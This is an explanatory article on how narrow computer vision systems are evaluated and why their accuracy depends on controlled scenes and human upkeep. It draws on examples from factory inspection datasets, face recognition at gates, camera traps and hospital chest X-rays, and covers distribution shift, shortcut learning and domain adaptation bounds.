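# How narrow computer vision holds up outside controlled conditions, and the human work that keeps it reliable

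## What a narrow recognition system does and how its errors are counted

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images. A narrow recognition system is computer vision software trained to give one kind of answer about images, such as a class, a location or a string of characters. Different systems read number plates, grade photographs of the retina for signs of disease, or pick out faulty parts on a production line, and none can perform the others' tasks.

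Narrow recognition systems can be very accurate under controlled conditions, where someone has fixed or limited in advance the light, the camera, the position, the background and the list of possible objects. Accuracy often falls in open-world deployment, where the operator cannot fix what appears in front of the camera or how it looks. Measuring how far accuracy falls, and how much human work it takes to maintain it, requires a way of counting errors.

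### Three kinds of answer

Classification assigns a whole image to one of a set of classes. For example, a phone app might label a photograph of a leaf "oak". Detection locates objects within an image, as when software draws a box around every car in a picture of a car park. Character reading turns the marks in an image into text, such as the digits on an electricity meter.

Classification, detection and text reading each need their own rule for what counts as an error. A classification is either right or wrong. A detection is seldom exactly right, so testers set a tolerance. Commonly, the area shared by the software's box and the true box must be at least half of the total area the two cover. For text, the error rate depends on whether testers score characters or whole strings. If errors are independent, software that reads each character correctly 99% of the time gets a seven-character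 plate right only about 93% of the time.

A research dataset of retired data-centre hardware shows how far apart the three can lie on similar pictures. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, collected photographs of drives, memory modules, power supplies and the like, and sorted them into 24 classes plus "none". Their best trained detector located the main part in 97.5% of the test images that showed such hardware, but gave it the right name in only 63.4%. The best classifier they trained scored 65.0% on the whole test set. Where annotators had typed in the identifier printed on a part and the character-reading software returned any text at all, its output contained that identifier 35.3% of the time. "The system works on 97% of images" and "the system works on 35% of images" could both describe this dataset, depending on the question. (The test set is deliberately hard: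 for each class, up to a quarter of the images came from cases on which the labelling software disagreed.)

### From labelled images to a test score

Building a system starts with images and their ground truth, the correct answer for each image, established independently of the system. People usually supply the ground truth by labelling the images, and they sometimes disagree. Lobandi and colleagues employed eight annotators, all engineering graduate students who knew the hardware. On 1,057 images that two annotators labelled separately, the two chose the same class 74.0% of the time. Annotators who saw the same image again about 200 tasks later repeated their earlier answer 84.0% of the time. Some of the mistakes counted against the software will therefore be the labeller's, but labelling mistakes do not explain most of them here. On the 782 images where the two annotators agreed, the best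 trained classifier still got about a quarter wrong.

The next step is training, which adjusts the software's internal values, often millions of them. A training program repeatedly feeds the software labelled images, compares each answer with the label, and shifts the values slightly to reduce the error. Because software can score well on its training images simply by memorising them, builders hold some images back, usually in two sets. They use the validation set to choose between versions and settings, and leave the test set alone until the end. The EU's AI Act makes the same division. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are used to fit the system's learnable parameters, validation data to help tune its other settings, and testing data to evaluate it independently.

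Once the system is in use, new images arrive without labels, so nobody knows how often its answers are right unless a person checks them.

The test score has to stand in for that missing knowledge. For a system $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with true answers $y_i$, the measured error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the whole expression is just the share of wrong answers. What the operator wants is the expected error, the average over all the images that the source could ever supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together license the step from one to the other. The test images must be independent of the system, they must be independent draws from one and the same distribution, and there must be enough of them.

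Builders can break the independence condition without training on a test image. If they try fifty versions and keep the one with the best test score, that score tends to overstate its accuracy because the test set was used to choose it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that such reuse, on the face of it, invalidates the method's statistical guarantees. The condition on size is easier to check, but the number of relevant images may be much smaller than the total. A test set of 10,000 images with 100 faulty parts measures performance much less precisely on faulty parts than on sound ones. If the software finds 90 of the 100 faulty parts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

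### The same-source assumption

Treating a test score as a forecast assumes that future images will come from the same source as the test images, with the same kinds of object in the same proportions, seen by similar cameras in similar light. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook, gives the example of car photographs. Pictures taken over a short period satisfy the assumption, but pictures from the last few decades do not, because car designs change, and software trained on them may fail to recognise new models.

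Freiesleben and Zezulka note that nobody can test this assumption directly. One reason is that the source is rarely well defined. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), which set out to build a new test set for a well-known collection of small images, concedes that it is hard to argue that new images come from exactly the same distribution when that distribution has no precise definition. The same difficulty arose with ImageNet, a much larger public collection. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers repeated its collection procedure as closely as they could, existing systems did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the images had been gathered.

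Developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test images. This cannot test the assumption that the two sets are alike, because a random split makes them alike. Any peculiarity of the collection, such as a lamp that was always on the left, appears about equally often in both sets. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes were moved. It had learned position and ignored shape. No number of further test images from the original source would have exposed this, because classifying those images by position gives the same answers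 as classifying them by shape.

Even large and varied image collections can differ in ways that a network can recognise. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three huge collections of internet images a picture came from, a task that people find hard. It was right 84.7% of the time on images it had not seen, where guessing would give 33.3%. They then set the same task with several random subsets of a single collection, and it soon became impossible except by memorising individual images. Such subsets have no general differences, so comparing a system's performance on them does not show how it would handle images from a different source.

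An average over image sources can hide large differences between them, as the hardware photographs show. One of the classifiers that Lobandi and colleagues trained scored 64.3% overall, but 84.7% on 297 product-catalogue shots and 42.1% on 178 photographs from marketplaces and auctions. Both sets are small and may differ in which parts they show, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. The overall score is of little use to an operator whose images all resemble the marketplace and auction photographs.

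A random split can also put copies of the same image in both the training and test sets, because collections gathered from the web are full of duplicates. In the hardware collection, a random split would have left 75% of test images with a near-duplicate in training. For a set of retail product images, *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) found that splitting by shuffled filename left 60.5% of test images with a pixel-identical copy in training. The problem is much smaller in some standard public collections. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) put the overlap between ImageNet's training and test images at under 2%.

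Near-duplicate images perhaps inflate a score less than one would fear. Lobandi and colleagues put withheld near-duplicates back into the training set, so that 37% of test images had one there. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 percentage points when measured against human labels, but by 3.0 points against labels produced by other software, because the classifier had memorised that software's label for each group of copies, right or wrong. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping all versions of a photograph on the same side of the split between training and test data. But even a random split without copies doesn't measure how the system handles distribution shift, such as a change of camera or site. For that, testers need images from a source that contributed nothing to training, and even then they learn only about that source.

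### The error table

Most systems give each answer a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1, that is meant to show how likely the answer is to be right. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system acts on its answer or raises an alert when the score is above it. Suppose a camera photographs 10,000 parts, 100 of which are cracked, and the software raises an alert when its score for "cracked" passes the threshold. All figures in this example, including those below, are invented.

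| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked parts found | 90 | 70 |
| Cracked parts missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 180 | 20 |
| Sound parts correctly passed | 9,720 | 9,880 |
| Total alerts | 270 | 90 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 33% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Prevalence | 1% | 1% |

A false alarm is an alert when no target is present, and a missed target is one that raised no alert. Recall is the share of targets that the system finds, which is 90 of 100 at the lower threshold. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, which is 90 of 270 here. Prevalence is the share of all images that contain a target.

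Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 doesn't change the software or the parts, so prevalence stays at 1%, but every other figure in the table changes. False alarms drop from 180 to 20 and precision more than doubles, but the system misses three times as many cracked parts. Which threshold is better depends on the consequences of missing a crack and of pulling a sound part off the line, which the table doesn't show.

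Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is nearly useless here. It rises from 98.1% at the lower threshold to 99.5% at the higher one, even though the misses triple. A device that never raised an alert would find no cracks but still score 99.0%, higher than the software at its lower threshold. The confidence scores are also suspect. At the lower threshold, every alert has a score above 0.50, but only one in three is correct, so a score of 0.50 from this system does not mean an even chance.

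A seller could use a familiar trick and quote 90% recall from one column of the table and 78% precision from the other, although no single setting in the table delivers both. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for testing image-analysis software, asks testers to fix one threshold for all classes and all measures, since anything else overstates performance. It also marks which measures depend on prevalence. Precision is one of them, because if cracks were rarer, a larger share of the same software's alerts would be false.

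### Five kinds of human work

Every row of that table depends on human work. Before the first photograph, people *prepare the scene* by mounting the lamp, fixing the camera in place, choosing a plain background and keeping unexpected objects out of view. *Labelling* supplies the ground truth for training and testing. Lobandi and colleagues' annotators needed 11,457 separate answers for one test set of nearly 10,000 images.

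Once the system is in use, people do *human review*, checking individual cases before or after the system's answers take effect. If a worker inspects every alert, the lower threshold in the example leads to 270 inspections and the higher one to 90. The worker will catch false alarms but won't see missed cracks, because they raise no alert.

Finding missed targets requires an *audit* of the whole system, in which people sample from all the images, including those that raised no alert, determine the correct answer for each again, and recalculate the error table. This is slow when targets are rare. At the lower threshold, 9,730 parts pass without an alert and 10 of them are cracked, so an auditor who examined 500 of those parts at random would find an average of about 0.5 cracked parts.

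*Repair* means fixing a fault found through an audit or a run of complaints. People may adjust the threshold, clean or replace a camera, label new images or retrain the software. Any of these changes can make the old error table obsolete, and then somebody has to test the system again.

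## How restricted tasks and controlled scenes make recognition reliable

One object can produce very different images. A steel casting lit from the left has a bright left side and a shadow on its right, and moving the lamp to the other side reverses this. Recognition software has to give the same answer for every image of the casting and a different answer for images of anything else. Developers can train the software on a wide variety of images, or they can restrict the scene and the task so that the images vary less. The most accurate systems usually depend heavily on such restrictions.

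### Eight restrictions and the errors they remove

Fixed light removes changes in brightness, shadow and glare that have nothing to do with the object. This matters in inspection, where the edge of a shadow can look like a crack. Operators usually mount their own lamps and block daylight with a hood or a filter, but the light may still change. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, note that ageing lamps and stray light can alter the illumination on a production line, and that software that isn't robust to these changes may reject good products.

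A fixed camera at a fixed distance keeps each object the same size and shape in the image. At twice the distance, a scratch four pixels wide shrinks to two, and software trained on the wider scratch may miss it. Tilting the camera makes a round hole look oval. Installers sometimes lose this consistency, for example when they mount number-plate cameras in ways the manufacturer doesn't recommend.

When every part also arrives in the same position, the software doesn't have to search for it or allow for rotation. It can compare each patch of the image with the same patch of a reference photograph, so a missing screw produces a difference in one expected place. But a part with no defects may produce differences everywhere if it has slipped sideways.

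A plain background makes the object's outline easy to find and contains nothing the software could mistake for the object. It also removes incidental clues, such as a workbench that appears only in the training photographs of faulty parts.

A short list of classes leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. A classifier can tell six castings of different sizes apart by outline alone, but a list of a thousand would probably include some that look almost the same. Even with 24 classes, the best detector on the *E-Waste-Bench* hardware photographs was far better at finding the main part than at naming it. A short list helps only if it is complete, because a classifier with no "none of these" option will assign a seventh kind of casting to one of the six.

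Cooperative subjects also help the software recognise them by stopping, facing the camera and taking off sunglasses, which prevents blur, turned heads and covered faces. People who don't know about the camera, or want to avoid recognition, don't do these things.

A second attempt can correct a temporary problem such as a blink, but not a lasting one such as a poor passport photograph. With a 5% failure rate per attempt, only 0.25% of people would fail twice if the failures were independent, but lasting problems make the actual share higher. A second attempt also gives an impostor another chance. If the software wrongly accepts one impostor in a million per attempt, allowing two attempts raises the rate to nearly two in a million.

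The last restriction is a directory that the answer must match. Suppose software reads seven-character number plates and checks them against a list of one million registered plates. Letters and digits can form about 78 billion such strings, so a random misreading would match a registered plate only about once in 78,000 times. Real misreadings are more likely to match a registered plate, because registered plates follow a pattern and confusing 8 with B may turn one valid plate into another. A directory still exposes many wrong answers, and postal address readers rely on the same principle.

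### CONSIGHT: lighting in place of software

In the 1970s, computers could measure a clean black-and-white outline but had great difficulty distinguishing a grey casting from a dirty grey conveyor belt. *Prospects For Industrial Vision* (1978), a paper given at a General Motors symposium, attributed the limits of industrial vision systems to inadequate ways of describing scenes, including the reflectance, texture and three-dimensional shape of objects. It proposed a general-purpose system with richer descriptions.

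*Development and Application of Vision Systems in General Motors* reports that the company had worked on machine vision since the late 1960s. For CONSIGHT, a system they described in 1979, its researchers changed the lighting to make an object's outline easy to find.

Two lamps projected slanting sheets of light from opposite directions, which met in one bright line across the belt. A camera directly above viewed only that line, which was unbroken when the belt was empty. A casting intercepted the sheets above the belt, so the light fell to one side, outside the camera's view. This left a gap in the line exactly as wide as the casting at that point.

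With only one lamp, a tall casting would have shaded the line before reaching it, and the computer would have counted the shadow as part of the casting. The second lamp, shining from the opposite side, kept the line bright until the casting arrived.

The computer recorded the gap each time the belt moved a fixed distance and combined these records into a two-dimensional silhouette. It used the silhouette to calculate the casting's position and orientation, and a robot arm then followed the casting along the belt and picked it up.

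Because the gap depended on height, the colour and dirtiness of the casting hardly mattered. That allowed General Motors to relax another restriction, that parts be in a known position. *A Vision–Controlled Robot for Part Transfer* (Holland, Rossol and colleagues, 1980) described a system that could find parts placed at random on a moving belt, amid visual noise typical of a factory, and that users could easily retrain for many complex curved parts.

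The first production installation was at a General Motors foundry in Ontario. Baumann and Wilmshurst (1982), in *Vision system sorts castings at General Motors Canada*, reported that it used three robots to sort up to six different castings at up to 1,400 an hour. Both authors worked for the company, and the hourly figure doesn't show how many castings went to the wrong place. The system still needed a flat belt whose movement was measured, a short list of castings, and space between them, since two that touched would have produced a single silhouette.

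### Two sets of factory photographs

Researchers can also compare how recent factory inspection software performs on easy and difficult scenes. MVTec Software, a German machine-vision company, released a set of photographs called MVTec AD in 2019 and a harder set, MVTec AD 2, in 2025. "AD" stands for anomaly detection, which means finding anything that differs from a product's normal appearance. Developers train the software only on photographs of defect-free products, because manufacturers can't foresee every defect before production starts.

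MVTec AD contains 5,354 photographs in 15 categories. *Multi-AD* (2026) lists ten kinds of object, such as bottles and screws, and five surfaces, such as leather and wood, with 73 types of defect in total. The dataset's makers produced the defects themselves and, according to the dataset catalogue Dataset Ninja, confined the damage to small regions, which made it easier to outline precisely.

Current software does almost perfectly on these images. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) tested INP-Former, a method published the year before. It extracts the main normal patterns from the photograph under inspection, tries to reconstruct the photograph's features from them, and reports a possible defect where the reconstruction is poor. It reached an AUROC of 99.7%, which means a randomly chosen defective image had a 99.7% chance of getting a higher anomaly score than a randomly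 chosen sound one. Guessing would give 50%.

Knowing an object's position contributes less to this result than one might expect. *HomographyAD* (2025) classes 11 of the 15 categories as aligned, although some of these are textures with nothing to align. The other four, screws, hazelnuts, metal nuts and grids, appear at varying rotations. INP-Former still scored at least 99.9% on hazelnuts, metal nuts and grids, and 97.5% on screws.

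The plain background seems to matter more, at least for some methods. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced the backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures but kept the same defects. The scores of popular methods fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and their ranking sometimes changed. The blended images are artificial, so a real cluttered workbench might lower scores by more or less.

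Even within MVTec AD, software with a near-perfect AUROC can miss many defects, because AUROC measures how well the software ranks images without using a threshold. Liang and Osorio Rivera set a threshold at two standard deviations above the average score of the defect-free test images. Only 63.6% of the 250 images with the smallest defects scored above that threshold.

MVTec AD 2, a defect-detection dataset, has more than 8,000 photographs in eight new categories, including glass vials, jars of fruit jelly, shiny cans, sheet metal, and heaps of overlapping rice grains or walnuts. Some of the defects are extremely small. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reported that, when the dataset appeared, the best methods tested averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, a measure of how well software marks each defective region while keeping false marks few.

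MVTec also varied the lighting. *SuperAD* (2025) lists at least four conditions for each category: regular, underexposed, overexposed and with additional light sources. To discourage developers from tuning their software to the test, the company keeps the correct answers for part of the test data secret and scores entries on its own server.

Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained INP-Former on MVTec AD 2 with the method's default settings. Its AUROC was 63.4%, against 99.7% on the older dataset. Under regular light alone it still scored only 68.2%, so most of the gap must come from differences other than lighting, such as the objects, the smaller defects and how well the method's settings suit them.

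Image size probably also affects reliability, because shrinking a detailed picture can erase a tiny scratch that the camera recorded. Liang and Osorio Rivera cite published AU-PRO results for two older methods on the hidden test images with regular light. Enlarging the input from 256 to 512 pixels across raised EfficientAD's score from 30.8% to 40.0% and PatchCore's from 28.8% to 41.9%.

### What changing the light did

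Two hidden parts of MVTec AD 2 isolate the effect of lighting. As MVTec explains, one contains images under regular light, and the other shows the same scenes under varied light. Scores on them use a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall, here calculated over individual pixels:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Unlike AUROC, F1 requires a threshold, and it is much more demanding. Software that finds a scratch but marks only half its length loses recall. The table gives average scores over the eight categories. ISVL won a public competition in 2025, and SuperADD is a method from Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues' 2026 paper of the same name.

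| Method | Regular light | Varied light | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| ISVL (2025) | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5% |

MSFlow was the best of the older methods under regular light, but it lost more than half its score when only the light changed. PatchCore's score barely fell, but it was already very low. The two newest methods are far better in both conditions and much less sensitive to light. Training partly explains this. Roming and colleagues multiplied the brightness of training images by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 so that their software would tolerate modest changes in brightness. They also used a newer, larger pretrained network.

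SuperADD's average score fell only slightly, but its score for cans dropped from 11.6% to 0.4%. Its score for fabric fell from 88.5% to 86.1%, and its score for rice rose slightly. A cannery would learn little from the average, and with a score of 11.6% for cans, the system would be unusable there even under regular light.

Roming and colleagues also had to choose a threshold without knowing the defects in advance. They held back one eighth of the defect-free training images and set the threshold from the software's scores on those. An earlier version of their method had picked the best threshold for each product using labelled test images, which a factory doesn't have for defects that haven't happened yet.

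MVTec AD 2 varies the lighting but provides little evidence about what happens when the camera also moves. Newer tests have started to vary both. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) presents a dataset with 120 photographs of each specimen, taken from several views under ten kinds of lighting.

### Faces at a gate and faces in a crowd

Face recognition also depends on the scene, but here the person being recognized can cooperate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on large collections of stored photographs and measures two error rates for comparisons between pairs of photographs. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that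 it rejects.

A higher threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so neither figure means much alone. For visa and border photographs, NIST sets each product's threshold so that the false match rate is one in a million, then compares the false non-match rates. For several years, the leading products have rejected fewer than 1% of genuine pairs at that setting.

Searching for a face in a large collection is harder, but good portraits make it manageable. In a NIST test published in 2018, the most accurate software missed the right person in fewer than 0.2% of searches among 12 million people. NIST's *Face in Video Evaluation*, published in 2017, tested software on people who were not posing. The best software identified about 94% of passengers filmed at a boarding gate. In a sports arena, leading products identified between 36% and 87% of people, depending on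 the camera's position.

Those figures don't reflect current error rates, because software has improved a great deal since. The two tests also used different collections and enrolled different numbers of people. The comparison between the boarding gate and the arena is more useful, because both tests used software of the same generation. Passengers at the gate walked through a narrow space towards a camera, while spectators in the arena could look anywhere and block one another from view.

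An automated passport gate is set up to take a picture of the traveller that closely resembles a passport photograph. Passport rules already require the passport portrait to show a full frontal face in even light against a plain background. The traveller places the passport on a reader, which retrieves this portrait from the chip. Since the passport narrows the possible people to one, the software only has to decide whether the traveller matches the portrait.

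Barriers and floor markings then put the traveller at a known distance from the camera. A screen or sign shows where to look, lamps light the face, and either the camera moves to the right height or the gate selects one of several cameras. Software can take a series of pictures and keep the best. If the face is turned or partly covered, the gate can prompt the traveller to try again, and an officer can take over if that fails too. The gate uses nearly every restriction described above, and travellers accept them because they want to get through.

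NIST's one-to-one figures therefore cover only part of a gate's performance, because they measure how well software compares existing photographs. A gate may turn away a traveller who is too short for the camera or never looks at it, and the software's false non-match rate would not include that rejection.

### Writing the scene into the accuracy figure

An accuracy figure describes a system in a particular scene. Liang and Osorio Rivera took a copy of INP-Former that its developers had trained on a different collection of factory photographs and ran it on MVTec AD without retraining. Its AUROC was 69.2%, compared with 99.7% for the version trained on MVTec AD's own products. Although both versions used the same method, the 99.7% figure would be a poor guide for a factory that installed the copy trained on other photographs.

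An accuracy figure should therefore come with a written statement of operating conditions. Makers of automated vehicles similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds a vehicle is designed to handle, which they call its operational design domain. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require providers of those systems to state the accuracy a user can expect and the known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it.

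For recognition systems, such a statement should give a range for each restriction and a way to check it. The table below is an example statement for the invented crack detector described earlier, at its higher threshold. The ranges are also invented. In practice, the builder would have to find them by testing the system at the limits of each range.

| Condition | Permitted range | Human work to maintain it |
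|---|---|---|
| Light | Brightness of a grey test card within 5% of its original value; no daylight | Check the card each shift; replace ageing lamps |
| Camera | 400 mm above the belt, focus locked | Clean the lens; measure again after any knock |
| Position | One part per image, turned by no more than 10 degrees | Adjust the guide rails; separate parts that touch |
| Background | Clean, matt black belt | Wipe the belt; replace it when it becomes shiny |
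| Objects | Two named part types from current suppliers | Report design changes before production starts |
| Test result | Recall 70% and precision 78% at threshold 0.80, with cracks in 1% of parts | Repeat the test when any condition above changes |

The last row includes the prevalence because precision depends on it. The statement should also give the source of the test images and how many of them showed cracked parts.

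The conditions under which a system's accuracy was measured can change once it is in use. *From Benchmarks to Reality*, by Heckler-Kram and colleagues, describes factories as generally stable but lists changes in product position, camera angle and focus alongside the ageing lamps. Someone has to notice and correct these changes, or the reported accuracy will no longer apply to the system.

The items in the right-hand column of the table are therefore part of the system's running cost, on top of the work of building the station. Someone has to choose the lamps, design a mount that fits the machine, test different angles and photograph enough sound parts for training. The trade magazine Control Design reports that thin industrial backlights are expensive and that designers also have to consider how to filter out stray reflections. A benchmark score doesn't reflect any of this labour, because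 the people who took the photographs had already done it. When a supplier claims that its software inspects parts without human help, a buyer should ask who will do the upkeep, such as cleaning the lens.

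## How accuracy falls when images look different

A factory can replace an ageing lamp to keep its images consistent and go on using its old accuracy figure, but a biologist who straps a camera to a tree can't choose the light, the background or the angle from which a bobcat walks past. Software that learned to recognise bobcats from other cameras' images then faces what statisticians call *covariate shift*, in which the images change but the right answer for any given image stays the same.

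In symbols, let $P_S(x)$ be the frequency of image $x$ in the source of the training images, and $P_T(x)$ its frequency at the target, the place of use. With $y$ for the answer, covariate shift means

$$P_S(x) \neq P_T(x) \quad\text{and}\quad P_S(y \mid x) = P_T(y \mid x)$$

The second condition can fail when the mix of species changes. A blurred night picture may fit a cat and a bobcat equally well, so the better guess depends on which animal is more common at the site. If bobcats become more common relative to cats, the picture is more likely to show a bobcat, and the shift is no longer purely covariate. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separates covariate shift from semantic shift, in which the new images show classes absent from training, such as an unfamiliar species. A change of site often involves both.

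### Animals at unfamiliar camera sites

Camera traps are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. They suit the study of covariate shift because the background at each site hardly changes and no photographer chooses the framing. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They trained software on images from ten sites, used one more site to choose between versions, and tested the software on the other nine.

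For a fair test at the familiar sites, the researchers trained on pictures taken there on even days and tested on pictures from odd days, so both sets covered the same seasons. All 20 sites were in one region, and the two test sets had a similar overall mix of species.

| Share of animals given the wrong class | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

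Cropping away the scenery cut the gap between familiar and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11, so the background probably explains much of it. But even on cropped animals, the software made 2.4 times as many mistakes at new sites, where the lighting and the type of camera could also differ. The new-site figures may slightly overstate accuracy, since the researchers used labelled images from one unfamiliar site to decide when to stop training.

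Training on more images from the same ten sites barely improved accuracy at new sites. The software correctly classified 80.6% of animals in cropped images when trained on a quarter of the images, 83.0% when trained on half, and 83.4% when trained on all of them.

Performance dropped much less at new sites for finding animals than for naming them. A detector's mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds, fell only from about 77% at familiar sites to 71% at new ones. Camera traps usually take a short burst of pictures, and when the researchers counted only the most confident detection in each burst, the score was about 85% at both familiar and new sites.

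These results come from 2018 software in one region. Accuracy can fall further in a new region, because the animals change as well as the scenery. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reported that accuracy sometimes fell "catastrophically" in new regions. Researchers are still working on the problem. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a newer method on the same American images and on a collection from the African savanna.

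### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

Software can also do well at familiar sites for the wrong reason. In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a feature that happened to accompany the label in its training images. For example, a network trained by Geirhos and colleagues distinguished stars from moons by their position. In a hospital, the shortcut may be a mark that the equipment leaves on the image.

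Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. They trained models to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used Indiana's only for testing. The scores below are AUROC, for which guessing would give 50%.

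| Training images | New images from the same source | Images from the other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| Mount Sinai | 80.2% | 71.7% | 75.6% |
| Both | 93.1% | – | 81.5% |

The 93.1% scored by the network trained on both hospitals was largely an artefact of pooling two very different hospitals, which made its drop to 81.5% in Indiana look like the largest. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would have scored 86.1%. Tested on each hospital separately, the network scored 80.5% at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at NIH, no better than in Indiana.

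A network can exploit the difference in pneumonia rates only if it can identify the hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH's test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left or right, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

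Within Mount Sinai, too, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake in 6,254 images. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards. The researchers noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the images themselves.

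The researchers then tested directly whether the pneumonia networks used the shortcut. They drew five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia. The groups differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
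|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 9% | 1% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 84.9% | 68.3% |
| 1% | 9% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 89.9% | 64.1% |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the networks scored higher at the two hospitals and lower in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but all five are in the expected order.

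Some of the difference between hospitals may come from the labels. Images from Mount Sinai were more likely than those from the other hospitals to be labeled positive when a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Labels may also explain part of the drop in *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images*, which repeated an experiment on a second Chinese hospital's images and found average F1 scores up to 19 percentage points lower. That hospital also used pathogen tests to establish the diagnosis, so the standard for a correct answer may have changed along with the images.

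A system can lose accuracy even on images from its own institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network for recognising COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 76% on the institution's first set of images and 67% on another set whose collection continued eleven months longer.

### A ceiling on the error, and why it is usually too high

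An operator would like to know how far accuracy could fall before moving a system to a new site. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a ceiling for tasks with two possible answers. The error on the new images is at most the sum of four things: the error on the old images, a measure of how different the two sets look to this type of classifier, an allowance for having only a sample of each, and the smallest combined error that any one classifier of this type could achieve on both. In symbols, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

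$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

Here $h$ is the trained classifier, and $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are its error rates on the source and target images. The set $\mathcal{H}$ contains every classifier that training could have produced, such as one network with every possible setting of its internal values.

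The term $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how much the new images differ from the old ones. Any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some fraction of the old images and some fraction of the new ones. The term is the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. It is at most 1, and calculating it requires no labels.

The square-root term allows for sampling error. It shrinks as $m'$, the number of unlabelled images from each source, increases, and it grows with the VC dimension $d$, which measures how flexible the set of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$ is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way.

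Finally, $\lambda$ is the lowest total of the two error rates that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that $\lambda$ is zero if one labelling rule is correct for both sources and $\mathcal{H}$ contains that rule. A large $\lambda$ means that no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does well on both, so training on the old images alone can't be expected to work.

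Each term is hard to estimate in practice. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled images from the new site, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt an old classifier. Finding the pair of classifiers whose rate of disagreement differs most between the old and new images is too hard to compute exactly for most useful types of classifier. The usual approximations come out too low, so the result can't be relied on as an upper limit on error.

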